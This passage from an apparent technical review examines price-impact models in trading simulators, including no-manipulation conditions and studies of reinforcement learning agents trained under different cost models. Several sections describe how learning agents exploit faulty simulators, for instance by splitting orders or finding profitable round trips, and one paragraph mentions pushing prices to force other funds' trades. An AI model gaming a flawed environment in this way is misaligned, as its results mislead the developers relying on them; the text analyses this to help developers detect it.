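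| Order | Share of daily volume | Square-root cost (basis points) | Profit, square-root cost | Profit, flat fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | 0.05% | 4.5 | $276 | $250 |
| $1.1 million | 0.11% | 6.7 | $370 | $556 |
| $2.5 million | 0.25% | 10 | $0 | $1,250 |
| $10 million | 1% | 20 | −$10,000 | $5,000 |
| $100 million | 10% | 63 | −$532,000 | $50,000 |

Under the flat fee, profit grows in proportion to order size without limit, as the scalper's does. For orders below about 0.06% of volume, the flat fee is the higher of the two costs, so testing a strategy with small orders would not expose the problem.

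The best order size depends heavily on the coefficient, because it is proportional to 1/*Y*². If the developer sets *Y* to 0.5 when the true value is 1, the most profitable order in the simulator is 0.44% of volume, with a simulated profit of about $1,480. The real cost at that size is 13.3 basis points, so the trade would actually lose about $1,480.

Charging the final impact on every share also somewhat overstates the cost. If the price climbs along the square-root curve while the order executes, the average impact cost per share is only two thirds of the final impact. Break-even then moves to 0.56% of volume and peak profit to 0.25%.

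A more serious error is to apply the law to each child order separately. If the agent splits the $2.5 million order into 100 equal pieces and the simulator treats each as new, the cost falls from 10 basis points to 1, since each piece is a hundredth of the size. The law applies to the total size of the metaorder, so splitting should not produce this saving. An agent in such a simulator would learn to send many tiny orders.

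### Round trips that should not pay

Once impact carries over to later prices, a simulator can contain a worse error, in which a trader can expect to profit from price impact alone. Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, consider a trader who has no opinion about where prices are going but knows exactly how trades move them. They define a price manipulation as a round trip with positive expected profit, and require that an impact model allow none. Used this way, the term describes a property of the model, not the legality of the trades.

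The condition has an economic basis. If a trader could enlarge a manipulation until its expected profit and Sharpe ratio were both infinite, the trader would always want to place a larger order, as with Buehler and colleagues' free strategies, and the market could not function.

Suppose each trade permanently moves the price by the square root of the number of shares traded, in cents, and fills at the average of the prices before and after it. A trader buys one share four times. The price rises by 1 cent each time, so the trader pays 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 cents above the starting price, or 8 cents in total. The trader then sells all four shares at once, which lowers the price by only √4 = 2 cents, from 4 to 2 cents above the starting price. Each share therefore sells for 3 cents above the starting price, or 12 cents in total, and the trader makes a profit of 4 cents.

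| Permanent impact | Paid for four single shares | Price before the sale | Received for four shares at once | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of trade size | 8 | +4 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 |
| Linear in trade size | 8 | +4 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 0 |

The profit grows quickly with size. Buying *N* single shares and selling them together earns (*N*² − *N*^1.5)/2 cents, which is 4,500 cents for 100 shares. Adding a spread or a commission removes the profit only on small trades. A charge of half a cent on each share bought or sold cancels the profit on four shares, but takes only 100 cents from the 4,500. Huberman and Stanzl prove that, when impact doesn't vary with time, permanent impact must be linear in trade size to rule out such profits, and that the result still holds if the trader pays a commission on every share.

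They also prove that purchases and sales of the same size must move the price equally. If buying a share raised the price by 1.1 cents and selling one lowered it by only 1 cent, a trader could buy 100 shares one at a time for 5,500 cents above their starting value, then sell them one at a time for 6,000 cents above it. The gain grows with the square of the number of trades, while trading costs grow only in proportion to the number of trades. Several studies have estimated different impacts for large purchases and large sales, so a developer who fits the two sides separately and uses the results in a simulator could introduce this error even with sound data.

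A trader can also profit from its own market impact when that impact varies over time. In an example from Huberman and Stanzl, the price starts at $10 and rises by $1 for each share bought in the first two periods, but does not respond to trades in the third. Buying 10 shares in each of the first two periods raises the price to $20 and then $30, so the purchases cost $200 and $300. Selling all 20 shares at $30 in the third period brings in $600, a profit of $100. A simulator with a thin market in the morning and a deep one in the afternoon has the same structure, although with realistic numbers the temporary costs may be large enough to prevent the profit. For linear impact that changes over time, Huberman and Stanzl show that such a profit is possible if and only if a matrix built from the impact coefficients has a negative eigenvalue, which a developer can check numerically.

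### When a trade skips its own permanent impact

Linear permanent impact is not sufficient by itself. Many simulators fill an order at the current price plus a temporary cost, and only then move the price for later orders. Suppose a trade of *q* shares pays a temporary cost of *a* × *q* per share and afterwards moves the price by γ × *q*. Over a sequence of trades, the trader's profit is

−*a* × (sum of *q*²) − γ × (sum of *q*ᵢ*q*ⱼ over all pairs of trades)

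On a round trip the trades add up to zero. Squaring that total shows that the sum over pairs equals minus half the sum of squares, so

profit = (γ/2 − *a*) × (sum of *q*²)

Every round trip makes money if *a* is less than half of γ, and none does if *a* is at least half of γ. Suppose γ = 1 and *a* = 0.25. A trader who buys four shares pays 1 cent above the starting price for each, and the price then rises to 4 cents above the start. Selling all four brings in 3 cents above the starting price for each, so the profit is 12 − 4 = 8 cents. With *a* = 0.5, the profit would be zero. Huberman and Stanzl prove more generally that no round trip makes money if the cost a trader pays is a symmetric function of trade size and is at least half of the linear permanent impact.

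The length of a time step can determine whether a simulator passes. In the linear Almgren–Chriss model, the temporary cost depends on the trading rate, so trading *q* shares over a step of length τ costs η*q*/τ per share. The condition becomes η ≥ γτ/2, so the same coefficients can be safe with one-minute steps but pay the agent to trade with one-day steps.

### Impact that fades

Fading impact reduces the profit in the square-root example but doesn't always eliminate it. If 10% of the accumulated price change disappears between trades, buying four shares one at a time and selling them together still earns 1.3 cents. If 20% disappears, it loses 0.7 cents. But if the trader then waits half as long between trades, only about 11% disappears each time, and the strategy is profitable again.

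Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, relates the shape of impact to its decay. His model is the continuous version of the propagator formula, in which *h* is a function of the trading rate. The main result is that exponential decay is compatible with no arbitrage only if impact is linear. The 2009 slides give a numerical example with square-root impact, exponential decay at rate ρ = 1 and a trading period of length 1. The trader buys at a rate of 0.2 for the first five sixths of the period and then sells at a rate of 1. The expected cost is −0.0017, an expected profit of about 7% of the impact cost of the purchases. The trader profits because slow buying moves the price more per share than fast selling does.

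A trader who buys at a steady rate and then sells at a steady rate can profit from a faulty impact model only if the two rates differ. Gatheral shows that when the rates are equal, the round trip always loses money if impact decays. A developer who tests a simulator with only equal rates will therefore see a loss even when the model is faulty, and could wrongly conclude that the model is sound.

For power-law decay *t*^(−β) and impact proportional to the trading rate raised to the power δ, Gatheral derives the condition

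β + δ ≥ 1

from a trader who buys very slowly and sells very fast. With square-root impact (δ = 0.5) and β = 0.3, for instance, his formula gives a profit when the trader buys at a hundredth of the selling speed. Published estimates of about 0.4 for β and 0.6 for δ lie right on the boundary, which suggested that the empirical formulas might just be consistent. The inequality is only a necessary condition, however. Schneider and Lillo (2017), in *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage*, note that a study by Curato and co-authors found profitable round trips that satisfy it.

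Lee (2026) proves in *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models* that, for power-law decay with any β between 0 and 1, only an impact function that is linear in the trading rate rules out price manipulation. For nonlinear functions, the proof constructs a profitable round trip in which the trader switches rapidly between buying and selling. With square-root impact, for example, suppose a trader buys at a rate of 1 for 80% of the time and sells at a rate of 4 for the other 20%. The purchases and sales cancel, but the average impact is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the price rises. As the switching gets faster, the cost of raising the price this way tends to zero. The trader profits by buying a small amount before the price is raised and selling the same amount afterwards.

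The model allows a profitable round trip, but Lee shows that, at the published estimates, it needs at least three stretches of trading at a constant rate. Tests that buy at one steady rate and sell at another would therefore all miss it. In practice, exploiting it could require very fast trading.

Adding trading costs to the model can make manipulation unprofitable, but only with the right kind of cost. With square-root impact, the gain from manipulation scales with the trading rate to the power 1.5. The cost of a spread is proportional to the rate, so it is too small to offset the gain at high rates, while a quadratic cost is too small at low rates. Lee proves that neither suffices on its own if the trading rate is unlimited, but that the two together do if their coefficients are large enough. If the simulator caps the trading rate, a wide enough spread suffices on its own.

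Models with concave impact remain in use because they fit the data well. Hey and colleagues proved a related result for trading at fixed intervals, that if the propagator has a finite starting value, any non-linear impact function allows some sequence of trades with negative cost. Lee points out that the sequence in the proof does not end with zero holdings. Hey and colleagues still used square-root impact in their own estimates because it explained futures prices about twice as well as linear impact. That choice is reasonable for estimating the impact of past trades but risky when an optimiser can choose the trades.

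### Concave impact without free money

The square root caused trouble because it applied to each trade separately. Every new one-share purchase started again at the steep beginning of the curve, however much the trader had already bought. The alternative is to accumulate the trades first and apply the concave function to the total:

| Order of operations | Price change | Consistent with the square root? |
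|---|---|---|
| Concave function first, then decay | sum of *G* × *h*(trade) | No, unless other costs prevent the profit |
| Decay first, then concave function | *h*(sum of *G* × trade) | Yes, for exponential and power-law decay |

The four-share example can be repeated with no decay and with each fraction of a share trading at the price of that moment. Buying the shares moves the price from 0 to √4 = 2 cents and costs 5.33 cents, the area under the square-root curve, however the trader splits the order. Selling them moves the price back along the same curve and brings in 5.33 cents, again however the order is split. If half of the accumulated volume fades before the sale, selling four shares takes the remaining volume from +2 to −2. The gains above the starting price and the losses below it cancel, so the sale brings in nothing and the round trip loses 5.33 cents.

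Aurélien Alfonsi and Alexander Schied had proved that order-book models of this kind are free of manipulation, which seemed to contradict Gatheral's result on exponential decay. Gatheral resolved the conflict by comparing the two cost formulas. In the order-book model, the accumulated volume decays exponentially. The concave function converts that volume into a price, which initially decays like a power law with β = 1 − δ, so the empirical relation β + δ ≈ 1 may simply reflect the shape of the book. Lee extends the class of manipulation-free models to those that combine power-law decay of the accumulated volume with any continuous impact function that never decreases and is zero at zero.

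### Latent liquidity

Latent-liquidity models explain why the impact function is concave. Most of the shares that people would buy or sell at some price are not in the visible order book, because people place those orders only when the price gets close. In *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (2015), Donier, Bonart and colleagues estimate that the visible book of a typical stock holds about a thousandth of a day's trading volume.

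Tóth, Lempérière and colleagues (2011) argued that the density of these hidden intentions forms a V shape around the current price. Few remain near the price because trading constantly uses them up, and their density grows in proportion to the distance from it. If the density at distance *d* is Γ*d*, the volume available up to that distance is Γ*d*²/2. An order of size *Q* therefore has to move the price by √(2*Q*/Γ). This is the square-root law, under which an order four times as large moves the price twice as far.

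Donier and colleagues extend this picture into a model that evolves over time. Buy and sell intentions drift randomly in price and vanish in pairs where they meet, which is the market price. A trader's purchases remove sell intentions at the current price, and the gap gradually refills from both sides. Without refilling, a trader who bought four shares and immediately sold them could sell only to the original buyers, at and below the starting price. Donier and colleagues prove that refilling never makes a round trip profitable on average.

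Their proof uses the average order book, ignoring random fluctuations, and assumes that the order is too small to change how everyone else behaves. The straight sides of the V probably extend only about 1% from the current price, so the model suits orders that last up to several hours and move the price by a fraction of a percent. Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2018) add trading intentions with different lifetimes, and find that impact is linear for very small orders and follows the square-root law for larger ones.

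*The "double" square-root law* (2025) finds in Tokyo Stock Exchange records that the square-root law already holds for individual child orders, so latent liquidity would have to operate on a much finer scale than most versions assume. The paper gives the impact of a child order of size *q* after a time *t* as proportional to √(*q*/(*t* + *s*₀)), where *s*₀ is a short delay. This may be accurate for child orders in real markets, but a simulator that simply added up such terms for any orders an agent sent would apply the square root before the decay. If each trade paid half of its own impact, trades spaced much less than *s*₀ apart would then reproduce the four-cent profit almost exactly.

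Itkin (2026), in *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact*, offers a construction that is easier to check. Let *D* be the gap between the (logarithmic) price and the price that would have held without the trader. Other traders notice the gap once it exceeds their individual thresholds and trade against it. The price responds linearly to what is left:

*L* × (rate of change of *D*) = trader's rate − opposing rate

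where *L* is the visible depth, a constant. At moderate sizes the opposing rate grows roughly as *D*², so a steady order pushes the price until *D* is proportional to the square root of the trading rate. To get the cost of a round trip, multiply the equation by *D* and add up over time:

cost = *L* × (final *D*)²/2 + total of (opposing rate × *D*)

The first term cannot be negative. The second cannot be either, because the other traders always trade against the gap. This holds however quickly their capacity recovers, but it requires constant depth. If depth rises while the price is displaced, unwinding becomes cheaper, as in Huberman and Stanzl's three-period example. Itkin also measures costs in logarithms of the price, and the proof doesn't cover costs in dollars.

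Itkin's model relies on the price that would have held without the order. Itkin acknowledges that this is an idealisation, since real traders cannot see that price. A market replay contains it, because the recorded prices formed without the agent. A developer could therefore add the model's response to a replay fairly directly, although Itkin has not yet fitted the model to market data.

An impact model can pass the round-trip test and still be unrealistic. *Diffusive in plain sight* (Bonart, 2026) starts from the fact that prices are approximately diffusive, meaning that successive changes are nearly unpredictable, and requires this to hold both with and without a given trader's orders. For a trader without information, the square-root law follows, and the accumulated impact must also be diffusive. Many propagator and latent-liquidity models do not meet that requirement. The argument also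 implies that impact must adapt to each trader's pattern of orders, so a formula fitted to one fund's trades may be wrong for an agent that trades differently.

### Second assets, second venues and other people's rules

A price impact formula that rules out profit from round-trip trades in one asset can allow it when the simulator adds a second. Suppose buying a share of A or B raises its own price by 1 cent, selling has the opposite effect, and each trade executes halfway through the price move it causes. Buying A also raises B by 1 cent, but buying B does nothing to A. Relative to the starting prices, a trader who buys B, buys A, sells B and then sells A pays 0.5 + 0.5 cents and receives 1.5 + 0.5, a profit of 1 cent. If buying B also raised A by 1 cent, the profit would be zero. Schneider and Lillo prove that cross-impact must be symmetric and linear to rule out such profits when the propagator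 is bounded. They found statistically significant asymmetries in data on Italian government bonds, but the bid-ask spread was larger than the profit from exploiting them with simple strategies. An agent could make that profit in a simulator that used the same estimates but had no spread.

Dark pools, trading venues that hide their orders and copy their prices from an exchange, can also let a trader profit from their own price impact. With linear impact, a trader who buys four shares on the exchange pays a total of 8 cents more than the shares were worth at the starting price. If the trader can then sell them in a dark pool at the new exchange price, 4 cents higher per share, without moving it, the sale brings in 16 cents more than the starting value, for a profit of 8 cents. Klöck and colleagues found that their model of an exchange with a dark pool rules out manipulation only under rather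 unrealistic parameter choices. The same calculation applies to a simulator in which market orders move the price but limit orders fill without moving it.

Developers can check for such trades before training starts. In *Option market making with hedging-induced market impact*, Aubert, Chevalier and Ly Vath (2026) built a simulator in which part of each price change is permanent and the rest decays. Before training a neural network to quote option prices in it, they established conditions that exclude arbitrage and manipulation in the model. Such proofs cover only the trades and responses in the model, and learning agents have found profitable round trips in simulators that nobody had analysed this way.

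Huberman and Stanzl's condition can also miss profits that come from other traders' rules. Some funds must buy or sell when a price crosses a set level. According to *Optimal attacks*, an undated working paper, a trader can profit from a round trip by pushing the price to that level and forcing those funds to trade, even in a market that satisfies the condition. Such a profit may exist in the real market too, and a simulator without the forced trades would understate it.

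## Agents trained under different cost models

An agent should learn to trade differently depending on which of these cost formulas it is trained under. Researchers can test this by training the same algorithm twice and changing only the cost model. Re-scoring is a different experiment that changes the costs charged to a trained policy but leaves its trades the same. For example, *AEL* (2026) applies costs of 5, 10 and 20 basis points to its portfolio agents' trades after the run.

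In the earlier example, a simulator omits a cost of 2 cents a share. Policies A and B from that example illustrate what each experiment measures.

| | Scored without the cost | Scored with the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the cost (picks B) | $17 | −$3 |
| Trained with the cost (picks A) | $7 | $5 |

Re-scoring measures the difference between the two numbers in the top row, which is the $20 by which the simulator overstated B's daily profit. Retraining adds the bottom row, and the right-hand column shows that an agent trained with the cost earns $8 a day more than one trained without it. A study that scores each agent only under its own training costs reports $17 and $5. The $12 gap is the $20 overstatement minus the $8 that retraining recovers, and a reader can't work out either amount from the gap alone.

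For a fee proportional to the amount traded, the best profit available is

best profit at fee *c* = maximum over policies of (profit before fees − *c* × amount traded)

A fixed policy's profit falls linearly as the fee *c* rises. An agent retrained at each fee can switch to the policy that earns the most at that fee, so re-scoring a fixed policy at a new fee understates what a trader who knew the fee could earn. The best policy also never trades more when the fee rises, by the earlier argument about omitted costs. Both statements assume that training finds the best policy, which it often fails to do.

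### Five algorithms on NASDAQ stocks

In *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, Abbade and Costa (2026) trained five standard reinforcement learning algorithms (A2C, PPO, DDPG, SAC and TD3) to trade NASDAQ 100 stocks. They used daily data from 2010 to January 2026 and kept the last tenth for testing. Some agents paid a flat fee of 10 basis points. The others paid Almgren–Chriss costs, here a half-spread of 5 basis points plus an impact charge that grows with the order's share of daily volume. Abbade and Costa trained agents both with default settings and with settings tuned by automated search.

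| Agent | Cost model | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Daily turnover | Average order, share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, untuned | Flat fee | 22% | 0.8 | 19% | 1% |
| TD3, untuned | Almgren–Chriss | 18% | 0.9 | 1% | 0.2% |
| TD3, tuned | Flat fee | 24% | 0.9 | 4% | 0.36% |
| TD3, tuned | Almgren–Chriss | 30% | 1.1 | 3% | 0.20% |
| PPO, tuned | Flat fee | 34% | 1.06 | 1.3% | 0.18% |
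| PPO, tuned | Almgren–Chriss | 25% | 1.03 | 1.1% | 0.14% |

Untuned TD3 changed the most, with its trading costs falling from $200,000 a day to $8,000. It was also the only stock-trading configuration that failed to beat an equal-weighted index fund, which returned 19%. Tuned PPO had the best return under the flat fee. Under Almgren–Chriss costs, its return fell by 9 percentage points, although its volatility also fell, from 19% to 15%. Tuned TD3's return rose by 6 points.

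Some agents traded more as training went on, even with the impact charge in place. Under Almgren–Chriss costs, untuned PPO's average order in the training data grew from 1% to 2.4% of volume over successive epochs (passes through the training period), and its turnover rose from 2.2% to 7.9%. Tuning lowered the level of trading but did not reliably stop its growth, although Abbade and Costa credit it with restraining that growth. Tuned PPO traded far less than untuned PPO, but its orders grew just as fast proportionally, from 0.25% to 0.65% of volume. Tuned SAC's turnover more than tripled, from 1.12% to 3.85%, while untuned SAC's stayed at about 8% throughout.

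In a second environment, agents could borrow money and sell short. Abbade and Costa did no tuning there and left out TD3. All four algorithms did worse than the index fund, and changing the cost model had mixed effects:

| Agent | Measure | Flat fee | Almgren–Chriss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Total return | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| PPO | Total return | 15% | 9% |
| DDPG | Sharpe ratio | −2.1 | 0.3 |
| SAC | Sharpe ratio | −0.5 | −1.2 |

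DDPG's trading costs and order sizes were similar under both cost models, so lower costs can't explain its improvement. Neither DDPG nor SAC changed from epoch to epoch, which suggests both settled on a policy very early. The environment also charged nothing for borrowing shares.

In a third environment, the agents chose portfolio weights. TD3's return rose from 26% under the flat fee to 32% under Almgren–Chriss costs, while PPO's fell from 31% to 28%. The other three agents' returns changed little.

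### How much the cost model explains

The differences in return between the tuned stock-trading agents are much too large to come from savings on trading costs. At a turnover of 1.3% a day, a fee of 10 basis points takes about 0.3% of PPO's capital a year, but its return differed by 9 percentage points. TD3's fees came to about 1% a year, and its return differed by 6 points. The agents must have held different stocks, or held them at different times. The cost model may have caused this, but many other things can change what a neural network learns.

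Random variation in training is the most obvious of these. Abbade and Costa describe one backtest for each combination of algorithm, cost model and settings. They don't mention repeating any with different random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights and its exploration. Two runs of the same algorithm with the same costs could easily differ by 6 or 9 points. The fall in untuned TD3's turnover from 19% to 1% is less likely to be due to chance, but it still comes from a single pair of runs.

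Tuning had about as much influence as the cost model. It cut TD3's turnover from 19% to 4% under the flat fee and raised it from 1% to 3% under Almgren–Chriss costs, so the gap between the cost models shrank from 18 percentage points to 1. The tuning search could also change the reward and the agent's inputs, so two tuned agents may differ in more than their trading costs.

Abbade and Costa searched for the settings with the best out-of-sample Sharpe ratio. They say they tuned on data up to January 2025 and reserved the rest of 2025 for the final evaluation. But the test period is the last tenth of a 16-year record, so it begins around the middle of 2024. If the published returns cover that whole period, several months of it were also used for tuning, and the tuned results would be somewhat too high under either cost model.

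The baseline simulator also charged trading costs, and for small orders they were probably higher than under Almgren–Chriss. Tuned PPO's costs fell by 55% under Almgren–Chriss while its turnover fell only from 1.3% to 1.1%, so it paid roughly 5 basis points per dollar traded instead of 10. Those 5 basis points are the half-spread plus very little market impact. In the portfolio environment, tuned TD3 traded more under Almgren–Chriss, with a daily turnover of 1.77% against 1.51%, but still paid about 15% less in total. For these agents, the experiment mostly compares a high fee with a low one.

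For untuned TD3, by contrast, costs fell 25-fold and turnover fell 19-fold, so nearly all of the saving came from trading less. The impact charge may have deterred its largest orders, which would not show up in the average of 1% of volume.

A cost model that charges more for every trade cannot raise the profit of the best policy, so TD3's better returns under Almgren–Chriss must have another source, such as cheaper small orders, imperfect training or better performance on new data. Abbade and Costa suggest that training with the impact charge produces a policy that generalises better to new data. In the portfolio environment, tuned TD3's annual out-of-sample return rose to 19.35% during training with the impact charge, but stayed near 16% with the flat fee.

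The idea is plausible because agents that learn from replayed prices can memorise them. In *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2023) showed an agent selling nearly all its holding at the highest price in its training record, which it could only do by remembering when that price came. A charge that rises with order size makes such a sale less attractive. But anything else that discourages large trades might have the same benefit, even if it didn't resemble real market impact.

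Abbade and Costa do not report how the agents trained under the flat fee would have scored under Almgren–Chriss costs. They report the equivalents of the $17 and the $5 in the table of policies A and B, but not of the −$3. Their results show that agents trained under the two cost models traded differently, sometimes very differently, but not that the flat-fee agents would have lost money under the more realistic costs or that retraining improved them. For small orders, the flat-fee agents might have scored higher under Almgren–Chriss, because their trading costs would have been lower.

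### Training with and without a fee

*Enhancing Financial Algorithms for Pairs Trading using Reinforcement Learning* (Petre-Luca, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives enough detail to estimate the missing number. Pairs trading is a bet that the price gap between two related stocks will return to normal, made by buying one and selling the other short. Petre-Luca trained PPO agents to do this, once without costs and once with a fee of 10 basis points. A "constrained" agent always had to hold the two stocks in opposite directions, while a "free" agent could choose each holding separately. Petre-Luca trained the agents on simulated prices and tested them on real prices from 2020 to 2023, with four random seeds per setting.

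The table shows results for Visa with Mastercard and for McDonald's with Yum! Brands. Its third column of figures is an estimate made by subtracting 10 basis points of each day's turnover from the return of the agent trained without costs.

| Agent and pair | Daily turnover, trained without → with fee | Annual return, no fee in training or test | Same agent, fee subtracted | Annual return, trained and tested with fee |
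|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, Visa/Mastercard | 21% → 9% | 7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| Constrained, McDonald's/Yum! | 14% → 7% | 4% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Free, Visa/Mastercard | 15% → 5% | 11% | 7.2% | 10% |
| Free, McDonald's/Yum! | 37% → 2% | 9% | −0.3% | 6% |

The estimates ignore compounding and start from rounded figures, but the method can be checked on a fixed trading rule for which the thesis reports results with and without the fee. For that rule, the subtraction gives 5.7% and 6.7% a year on the two pairs, compared with published results of 5% and 7%.

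In all four cases, turnover fell by at least half, and the retrained agent's return was 1 to 6 points a year higher than the old agent's estimated return after subtracting the fee. However, returns for the agents trained without fees varied by 3 to 5 points between seeds, so four seeds are not many for judging gains of this size. This variation is also a reason for caution about the single runs on NASDAQ stocks.

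The constrained agent learned to trade less, but its returns of 3% and 2% were still below the 5% that the thesis assumes for cash. It also did worse than the fixed rule, which buys or sells only when the price gap is unusually wide and otherwise holds cash. Even after training with the fee, the agent kept more than 80% of its capital invested, so it had not learned to stay out of the market when there was nothing to gain. Petre-Luca assumes that every trade fills and that none moves the price, so the experiment covers only a proportional fee.

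Some agents cannot learn to limit transaction costs because they don't know what they already hold. *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (2026) left these costs out of training and deducted them only in testing. The cost of a trade depends on the previous position, which the agent could not observe, so in the same market conditions it would have had to choose the same new position whatever it already held. The paper calls its evaluation conservative relative to the training objective.

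Adding a fee can also stop an agent from learning. In *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards*, Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents to shift money between stocks, bonds and a mixture of the two. When they charged the full cost of 0.25% from the start, the agents often settled on a constant allocation or did poorly on new data. Early in training, an agent trades more or less at random, so it incurs trading costs long before it sees any benefit. The researchers therefore started with no cost and gradually raised it to the full rate. On average over 20 runs, agents trained this way generalised better when the training data also included reshuffled market history.

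An agent with a constant allocation pays very little in costs, so low turnover alone isn't evidence that an agent has learned to trade carefully. Untuned TD3, with a turnover of 1% and a return just below the index fund's, might have learned to do so or might only be holding a constant allocation.

Changing trading costs can also appear to change which algorithm is best. *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning* (2026) retrained two learning methods at half, normal and double fees and slippage. One method trailed the other by 1.26 basis points a day at half cost, but led by 3.90 at normal cost and by 2.03 at double cost. The 95% intervals for all three differences include zero, so the reversal may be noise. Abbade and Costa report no such intervals for their claim that the cost model changes the ranking of algorithms.

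### Learned policies against known optima

A few trading problems are simple enough to solve mathematically, so an agent's response to a cost can be checked against the correct one. The correct response depends on the form of the cost. If the cost grows with the square of the trade's size, the agent should move part of the way towards its ideal position at every step, and more slowly when trading is expensive. Under a proportional fee, it should not trade while its position is close enough to the ideal one, because a small correction gains less than the fee. This range of positions is called the no-trade region.

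In *Deep Deterministic Portfolio Optimization*, Chaouki, Hardiman and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this kind with DDPG. The agents received a forecast of the next return and had to learn the costs from their rewards. The table gives the average reward over 16 seeds, but the last row excludes agents whose training diverged.

| Cost and limit on risk | Best known policy | Learned, clean rewards | Learned, noisy rewards |
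|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic cost, penalty on large positions | 0.681 | 0.665 | 0.596 |
| Proportional cost, penalty on large positions | 0.254 | 0.241 | 0.181 |
| Proportional cost, cap on position | 0.901 | 0.856 | 0.842 |

The agents learned the no-trade region without any prior information that one existed. Adding realistic noise to the returns reduced their performance much more than the fee had, with a shortfall of 29% in the second row. The cap caused the most trouble. The best policy under the cap jumps straight from one limit to the other, and half of the agents diverged until the researchers added a smooth penalty for exceeding the cap.

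Brini and Tantari (2023), in *Deep reinforcement trading with predictable returns*, made a similar comparison under quadratic costs. On average, 20 agents using a deep Q-network came close to the best possible profit, while agents that stored their estimates in a table hardly reached half of it. Brini and Tantari set the range of allowed trades based on the optimal policy, which gave the agents a hint about the right trade size.

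*Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) applied the same test to option hedging. A dealer who has sold a call option (the right to buy a share at a set price) loses money if the share rises or becomes more volatile. To offset this risk, the dealer trades the share and a second option, which is much more expensive to trade than the share. The paper added a no-trade region to agents trained to hedge this way and let an optimiser choose its width. The best width was zero without trading costs and grew as costs rose, as the theory predicts.

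In *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi (2026) first trained a PPO agent without costs in a simulated market where the best hedge is known, and the agent closely reproduced that hedge. They then retrained it with a fee on both instruments. Their score is the average profit minus its variance, in percent of the initial share price, so higher is better.

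| Fee on the second option | Cost-blind hedge, re-scored | PPO, retrained | Option turnover, hedge / PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.23 | −0.26 | 4.22 / 2.33 |
| 5% | −0.87 | −0.51 | 4.22 / 2.35 |

At the 5% fee, the retrained agents clearly beat a hedge that ignores costs. But they traded as much of the option as the agents trained at 1%, when a fee five times higher should have made them trade less. If the 1% agents' option costs are multiplied by five and their results otherwise vary as before, they score about −0.48, which is no worse than the agents trained at 5%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore seems to come from training with some fee, rather than with the right one. The 1% agents were probably trading too little, since the hedge that ignores costs scored slightly better at that fee.

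The agent trained with costs may also behave differently from the cost-free agent partly because its learning problem was harder. Without costs, each of the 300 trading decisions affects only the next reward, so Colombi and colleagues could train the agent to look one step ahead. With costs, today's position affects tomorrow's trading costs, so the agent had to learn from rewards much further in the future.

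*Optimal execution in a fractional setting with reinforcement learning* (2026) trained an agent to sell a holding over time under impact costs. The agent recovered the Almgren–Chriss schedule when price changes were unpredictable, the case where that schedule is optimal, and outperformed it when they were predictable. Training used the Almgren–Chriss solution as a baseline, which made the task easier than learning from rewards alone.

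An agent can fail badly even when the simulator charges the right cost. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained PPO agents to act as a broker who takes on clients' orders and offsets them in the market. With random client orders, the best policy earned 0.13 on average, while the PPO agents lost about 7 over five seeds. The network was large enough to represent the best policy, since it could learn that policy when the researchers supplied the correct actions. The fault seemed to lie in the part of the agent that estimates future rewards, which identified the better of two similar actions only 51.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

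Wong and Campajola then changed the execution cost and compared three policies under the new cost: the old optimal policy unchanged, the old policy with an adjustment learned by PPO, and the optimal policy for the new cost.

| Execution cost | Old policy, re-scored | Old policy with learned adjustment | Best policy for the new cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.2963 | 0.3015 | 0.5301 |
| Unchanged | 0.0688 | 0.0690 | 0.0688 |
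| Raised by half | −0.1616 | −0.1615 | −0.1578 |

When the cost rose by half, the old policy was still nearly optimal, so retraining could gain little. When the cost halved, the best policy earned far more than the old one, but the learned adjustment closed only 2.22% of the gap. All five seeds improved, so this small effect was real. An agent that hardly changes its trading after a developer corrects the cost model may already be close to the best policy, or may have failed to find a much better one. Its turnover and profit look much the same in both cases, so the developer can tell them apart only by comparing the agent with a known optimum.

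## The same strategies scored under different execution assumptions

Re-scoring the same strategies avoids the random variation that retraining them would introduce. A broader version keeps the policies and market prices fixed but changes how the simulator fills orders, which can also alter later trades. Re-scoring can show that a ranking of strategies depends on the execution assumptions, but not how an agent would adapt to the new costs. It is also a poor guide to real profits unless the simulated costs match real ones.

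### Twelve policies on the same price paths

In the most detailed experiment of this kind, Xue had twelve policies trade the same artificial price paths under six execution settings. Seven were classical rules, such as buying and holding, following momentum or choosing weights at random. The other five took their signals from language models: gpt-5.5, gemini-3.1-pro, claude-opus-4.7, glm-5 and deepseek-v4-pro. Xue prompted these models but did not train them in the simulator. Each model received recent prices, the portfolio and feedback on risk, and returned a number between −1 and 1 for each asset. Shared code then converted these numbers into orders. The prompt did not mention the execution setting, so the setting could affect a model's output only through the holdings left by earlier fills.

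In each run, a policy started with $100,000 and made 12 decisions. The first 2,160 runs covered three kinds of market (calm, highly volatile and prone to jumps), with ten random paths for each. Another 302 runs repeated some of the language-model queries to measure how much the answers varied, bringing the total to 2,462.

The simulator fills an order at

fill price = closing price × (1 ± [*s*/2 + *s*₀ + κ × *q*/*V* + λ × *v*])

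with a plus sign for purchases and a minus sign for sales. The terms in the bracket are:

- *s*/2, the half-spread
- *s*₀, a base slippage of 2 basis points
- κ × *q*/*V*, linear market impact, where *q* is the number of shares filled, *V* is the market's volume in that time step and κ sets the strength of the impact
- λ × *v*, a charge for volatile moments, where *v* is the gap between the step's highest and lowest price as a fraction of the close, and λ is 0.1

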